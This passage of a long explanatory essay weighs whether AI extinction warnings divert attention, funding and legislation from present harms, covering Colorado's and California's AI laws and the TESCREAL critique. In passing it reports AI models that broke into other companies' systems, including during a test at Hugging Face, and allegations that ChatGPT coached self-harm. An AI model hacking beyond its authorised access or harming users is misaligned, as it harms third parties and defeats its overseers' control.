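The experiments provide little evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both discrimination and extinction eight out of ten without giving anything up, but an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. The control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes a similar view. It treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

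Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI hype, drew the same distinction when the paper came out. He said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the worry about policy had come true either, because he had seen the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions benefit from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

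It is also doubtful that extinction was getting much public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want the public to demand action, so they are unlikely to have hoped for these results. But all the results predate September 2026, when the warnings came from inside the AI companies and got far more coverage.

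### Money

Nobody appears to have published recent totals that count spending on existential risk and spending on present harms by the same rules. That would be hard to do, because a grant for testing whether people can talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, for example, could count as either.

The closest evidence is a late-2023 analysis of grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it for much of their own evidence. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the existential-risk side. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the pause letter, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford also gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. On 1 November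 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over what period.

The same author found that Google searches for the best-known AI ethics scholars and organisations mostly held steady or rose after extinction became news. A simple statistical model suggested that interest in extinction had reduced interest in copyright and raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author called this weak evidence, because other things could have driven both kinds of search.

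All this makes an early collapse in funding for AI ethics implausible, but it doesn't rule out that funding grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. The author also admitted that foundations can take more than a few months to change course.

Even accurate funding totals would not show where the money would otherwise have gone. Effective altruists who stopped funding AI safety would probably turn to pandemics or malaria before biased hiring software, so much of their money would not have gone to DAIR anyway. Competition between the two kinds of work is more plausible inside a government body with one budget and one staff, such as the British institute that dropped bias from its remit.

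### Two state laws

Diversion would do more lasting damage in law than in attention or money. In the United States, Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to deal with discrimination, while California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025 to deal with catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 lets developers of the most advanced models design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose what they do and gives the state some power to check it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws. A year after it passed, they were still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed those companies' published frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

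Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, and that it lost safety and liability provisions as a result. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He said it could burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. The second objection is close to what the critics say. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in of 2026, as Pho (2026) found in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. California's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed "speed limits" for AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

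Colorado's act fared worse. It would have made companies assess in advance whether their systems might discriminate. Technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates criticised it, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Governor Jared Polis spent two years urging them to revise it. He also backed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In December 2025 President Trump named the Colorado statute in an executive order against state AI laws (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the act, and the Justice Department moved to join. A court then suspended enforcement, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado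 AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

Within weeks the legislature replaced the act, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. They apply when software materially influences a decision about someone's job, housing, loan, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The company must tell the person that it is using the software and, if the decision goes against them, explain the software's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before taking it to court.

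Colorado's new law drops the bias audits and the duty to assess the risk of discrimination beforehand, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports. The news site ArcaMax called the new law a weakening, but noted that few other states have any law on the subject. A task force convened by Polis, which included technology companies, worked out its terms. Business groups want more time even for this version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules appear.

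The law on catastrophe spread to other states, while Colorado's law on discrimination shrank before it took effect. This fits the critics' prediction, but the main opponents of the discrimination law did not appeal to extinction. xAI argued from free speech and equal protection, and business groups from cost and practicality. Musk is a strong example of someone who takes one kind of harm more seriously than the other, since he signed the pause letter in 2023 and backed a slowdown in 2026, while his company, xAI, sued to kill a law against discrimination. But xAI could have brought the lawsuit, which helped stop Colorado's law, even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

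California's legislature has also kept working on present harms since it passed SB 53. In 2026 it passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state has such a ban. But California passes an unusual number of AI laws, and a legislature that passes few might have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk.

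In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies, and Idaho cites "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in its complaint. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and had found no other incident comparable to the July break-in. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims, but Idaho's lawyers evidently thought they could raise a threat to civilisation without distracting a judge from harm to teenagers.

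Discrimination is not among the reported allegations. Meta had agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to young users. There is strong political support for acting on some present harms, most of all harm to children. There is little for acting on discrimination, and the Justice Department itself has attacked Colorado's rules on it. Ending talk of extinction would do little to change that.

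### If talk of extinction did divert attention

Even if better evidence showed that talk of extinction takes something away from present harms, the risk could still be real. A scan for a suspected tumour takes up time that another patient could have used, and whether the hospital should do it depends on how likely and how dangerous the tumour is. Similarly, anyone who argues that people should stop talking about extinction because it diverts attention needs a view of how likely extinction is. Many of the critics think the danger is imaginary, but then their argument depends mostly on that belief rather than on the diversion.

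Nature made the same leap in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted it with "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply from 2024, starts from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle is a reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't determine how much money to spend on it. The 2023 funding analysis concludes that the debate about distraction is unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. However, legislators have to set priorities while people still disagree about the risks.

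Swoboda and colleagues also argue that concern for one harm can raise concern for another. Extinction could happen in many ways, so someone who takes it seriously has reason to look at many kinds of risk. Their best example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement in the year extinction first made headlines. They concede there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, for example, would help with present harms but might do nothing about extinction.

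The events of 2026 allow a stronger reply, that more capable AI would make present harms worse. A model that can break into a company's systems could also help a fraudster or a stalker, and the more a system can do, the more decisions about staff employers will be tempted to hand over to it. People who care only about present harms would therefore have a reason to want slower progress. Gebru already supports part of this position, since she wants more time for testing. But the argument supports a slowdown more than it supports a law like SB 53, which would not apply to a biased loan program because such a program need not be advanced.

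Critics can answer that agendas and budgets are finite, even if the two concerns are compatible in theory. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the review on anthropomorphism, write that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

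Attention and money are limited, but talk of extinction could draw them from subjects that have nothing to do with AI. It is most likely to compete with present harms where someone has already set aside a fixed amount of time or money for AI. At the British summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing national and international processes could address them better.

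## Does the TESCREAL critique explain why AI companies talk about safety?

Several companies that warn of an AI catastrophe are racing to build the kind of AI they warn about. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offered an explanation in "The TESCREAL bundle", an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, whose followers expect technology to bring either utopia or extinction. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

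The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a July 2023 event, Torres recalled that the two of them kept having to list the same affiliations after each name. Nick Bostrom was one example. He is a transhumanist philosopher who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity and helped to found longtermism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* matches each ideology to its founders and organisations. In outline, the seven are:

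| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s, around Max More's Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | A sufficiently intelligent AI will keep improving itself until it far surpasses humans |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans should transform themselves, colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
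| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better, a project of the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres start with eugenics, which they divide into two waves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, describes the first as the movement that began with Francis Galton. Its followers wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none, so that the population would change over generations. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Globaia notes that Julian Huxley, who named it in 1957, was president of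 the British Eugenics Society.

The paper gives four reasons for treating the seven as one bundle. They share this ancestry, and many people belong to several of them. They promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse. Racist, sexist and ableist attitudes from the first wave persist among their followers. They also have enormous influence, partly because of tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires such as Musk, Altman, Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried.

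Gebru connects the bundle to AI by tracing people and funding. She told the Truthdig audience that the link became clear to her when she read the first book on AGI, from 2007. One of the people behind the book was Ben Goertzel, the leading modern Cosmist, who wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. Shane Legg, whom she also places in the bundle, co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel and Musk invested in it. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a counterweight. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which got hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, mostly from Bankman-Fried.

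This is good evidence about where three leading companies came from, but weaker evidence about the origin of the goal of building machines with human-like intelligence. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed building such machines in 1955, decades before anyone organised a transhumanist movement. Gebru replies that AI has had eugenicist undertones since McCarthy's day. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account ignores many other strands in the history of AI. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres traces the movement itself to both nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism and eugenics.

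Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI has produced systems that have no defined purpose and consume vast amounts of energy and data. Gebru had already argued, in the reply to the pause letter, that describing AI as humanlike shifts blame away from its makers. She and Torres add that calling AGI a safety problem does the same, because a company can then present itself as "safeguarding humanity's future, while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

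Longtermism gives a reason to treat present harms as minor. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^48 would save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone alive today. Compared with such numbers, the 1.3 billion people living in poverty hardly count. Gebru thinks billionaires find this convenient because it justifies trying to save humanity rather than giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. Her example was Musk, whose company faced a large racial-discrimination case in California.

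### Can anyone test a system with no defined task?

The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. Engineers test a system against a description of what it is for. A system meant to do everything has no such description, so nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems."

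Suppose that a team builds a speech recogniser for Amharic, to transcribe phone calls to a clinic. The team knows roughly who will call, in which dialects and on what sort of line. It can record a sample of calls, pay people to transcribe them and compare the results. The usual measure is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds and N the number the callers spoke. If the software gets 60 words wrong, leaves out 25 and adds 15 in a sample of 2,000, the rate is 5%. The team might decide beforehand that the rate may not exceed 10% for any dialect. If the rate is 25% for callers from one region, the software has failed, and the team knows whom it would have harmed.

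Now suppose that the team sells a model that anyone can ask anything. One person uses it to transcribe a call, another to identify a rash and a third to draft a threatening letter. The team can't list every possible request, and a wrong diagnosis is much more serious than a wrong word in a transcript. The deeper problem is statistical, because test results support conclusions only about cases similar to those tested, and without a defined use, nobody knows which cases to test.

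Software with a narrow task can still be unfair. The face-analysis products that Raji and Buolamwini studied did worse on darker-skinned women, but because the task was narrow, the two researchers could measure the failure and show it to the companies. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar case for specific engineering and social goals, mainly on scientific grounds. A reader can reject everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics and still accept their advice on what to build.

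Defenders of general systems can reply that developers may test them for capabilities, and customers may test them on their intended use. Google DeepMind's proposed "Levels of AGI" grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI really be the goal of artificial intelligence research* mentions it as an attempt to define AGI. A developer can also check for particular dangers, such as whether a model can break into a network. The clinic can run a general model on the same recorded calls as the recogniser and hold it to the same 10% limit. In mathematics, a proof checker can test each answer.

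This reply refutes the claim that nobody can test a general system at all. It does not refute the narrower claim that no set of tests can show such a system to be safe for every use, and companies release their models for almost every use. The clinic has a reason to test the model's transcription, but nobody in particular has a reason to test what happens when a lonely teenager treats the same model as a therapist, unless the law gives the developer one.

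Some researchers who fear extinction have reached a similar position. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in Science, want governance to address AI systems that nobody can safely test. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the worry is plausible. Gebru says with regret that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has gone into "full-blown Doomer mode", but the two are closer than her description suggests on whether developers can adequately test the most ambitious systems.

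### Do the seven ideologies belong together?

The best-known attack on the TESCREAL grouping is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan still thinks the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider unaware of these assumptions will find the quarrel baffling.

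Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as though they shared a creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru partly accepted this at the Truthdig event, where she said that the ideologies behind the later letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism. She suggested that the urge to maximise something unites all seven. But Torres answered that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. If so, someone who gives money for malaria nets has no obvious connection to Huxley, because neither transhumanism nor the urge to maximise is common to all seven ideologies.

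James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they agree with some of the criticism, especially of the technology elite, but they think Gebru and Torres treat a set of conflicting philosophies as a plot and overlook the progressive wing of each. They were still making the case in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. Transhumanism does have socialist ancestors, among them the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. This complicates Gebru and Torres's genealogy but doesn't refute it, because many early twentieth-century socialists were also attracted to eugenics.

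Torres answers the charge that the members disagree by saying that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Both, Torres says, want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that the two sides' visions are "more or less identical". This may be right about the distant future, but it explains little about the present, when one side wants to stop building AGI and the other wants to build it faster. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer on policy to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

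*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a 2025 article by Alexander Thomas, groups these people more simply as the "up wing", meaning people who see radical technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes. This definition rests on one belief, so a reader can check whether a given person holds it.

Other critics accuse Gebru and Torres of judging ideas by their origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives TESCREAL's opponents their own acronym and traces their ideas from early modern polemics against Calvinism through reactionary Romantics to the anti-globalisation movement. Such a history is no reason to drop an objection to wrongful arrests. *Against TESCREALISM*, a post by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar point about money, arguing that a donation from Thiel would not make the Red Cross wicked.

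Besides the argument from ancestry, Gebru and Torres say that the old attitudes persist. They point to a widespread preoccupation with IQ and to leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, whose work many scholars consider racist. Torres, who spent years in this community, was surprised to find so many examples. A collection of the worst remarks can show that such attitudes exist in a community, but not that they are more common there than among other programmers or philosophers, which a survey with a comparison group could test.

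Even a damning survey of founders' beliefs would not show that those beliefs explain what their products do. If language models pick up racism from internet text, as "Stochastic Parrots" argued, a company run by people who had never heard of eugenics would get much the same result from the same text.

Brennan also defends the movement's conduct. Torres emphasizes its thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it is better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophers have always used grotesque examples, and that longtermists mostly treat arguments from minute probabilities as paradoxes to solve. People who work on AI risk usually do so because they think the danger is large and near, so their reasons don't depend on the figure of 10^58. Open Philanthropy,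 a large effective altruist funder, supports charities that help people alive now as well as work on the far future.

This argument is persuasive about most effective altruists but less so about the few who run large companies or control large fortunes. Bankman-Fried is a bad case for Brennan, although Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud. Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's hopes for an end to economic growth and asking what would become of premature babies who need ventilators, which is a good question but has no bearing on who founded DeepMind.

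The hardest cases for the theory are people who came to fear AI from outside all seven groups. Gebru concedes that neither Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, belonged to the bundle. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and notes that one of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI. Such contact may explain how the two men encountered the argument, but not whether they accepted it because it was good. Gebru compares the movement to a secular religion, but if every new believer counts as a convert, no believer can be evidence against the theory.

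Gebru and Torres have a better defence against a related objection, Brennan's remark that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies. They acknowledge that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them. An engineer can work towards a goal without ever having considered the founders' reasons for choosing it.

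### Conviction or business?

The September 2026 split over slowing AI supports part of the theory. Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted slower progress, and all three lead companies with roots in the circles that Gebru and Torres describe. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies have other origins, did not want a slowdown. However, Andreessen is also on the paper's list, and he opposes delay. Knowing which of the seven ideologies an executive favours predicts what he will say about catastrophe better than knowing only that he fits somewhere in the bundle. Money could also explain some of the split, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

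Gebru's own account of Musk supports a commercial explanation at least as well as an ideological one, because a businessman with no opinion about posthumans might behave as she describes. She says he warns of apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading laboratory. He did so after Google bought DeepMind and again after Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and each time he helped start a rival.

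AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies talk about AGI because doing so is useful to them. Claims about AGI make the technology seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will, and they give governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use. At the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank promised President Trump AGI within his term while launching a huge data-centre project. The promise helped promote the project whether or not Son believed it. This explanation doesn't depend on a link to eugenics, and it covers companies like Nvidia, which publishes a frontier safety framework but didn't come from any of the seven TESCREAL movements.

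Gebru and Torres make the historical claims that transhumanism descends partly from eugenics and that people from the TESCREAL movements founded and funded several leading AI laboratories. Records of who joined, wrote and paid for what can settle both claims, and the existing records support them. To show that the ideologies also caused the race to build AGI, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that companies without such founders would have been slower to pursue it. Google's purchase of DeepMind and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI suggest that ordinary corporate ambition became the main driver early on.

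The claim about accountability could be about effects or about motives. To test whether safety language helps companies escape blame, researchers could compare how regulators, courts and journalists treat companies that use it with how they treat companies that don't. Proving that executives use it in order to escape blame would take private messages, or a pattern of executives warning of catastrophe in public and dismissing it among themselves. The histories of the seven TESCREAL ideologies can't supply that proof. If anything, they suggest that some of the founders meant what they said, since they belonged to groups that worried about AI long before there was a product to sell or a regulator to avoid. The states now suing OpenAI may be better placed to find out what executives intended, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages.
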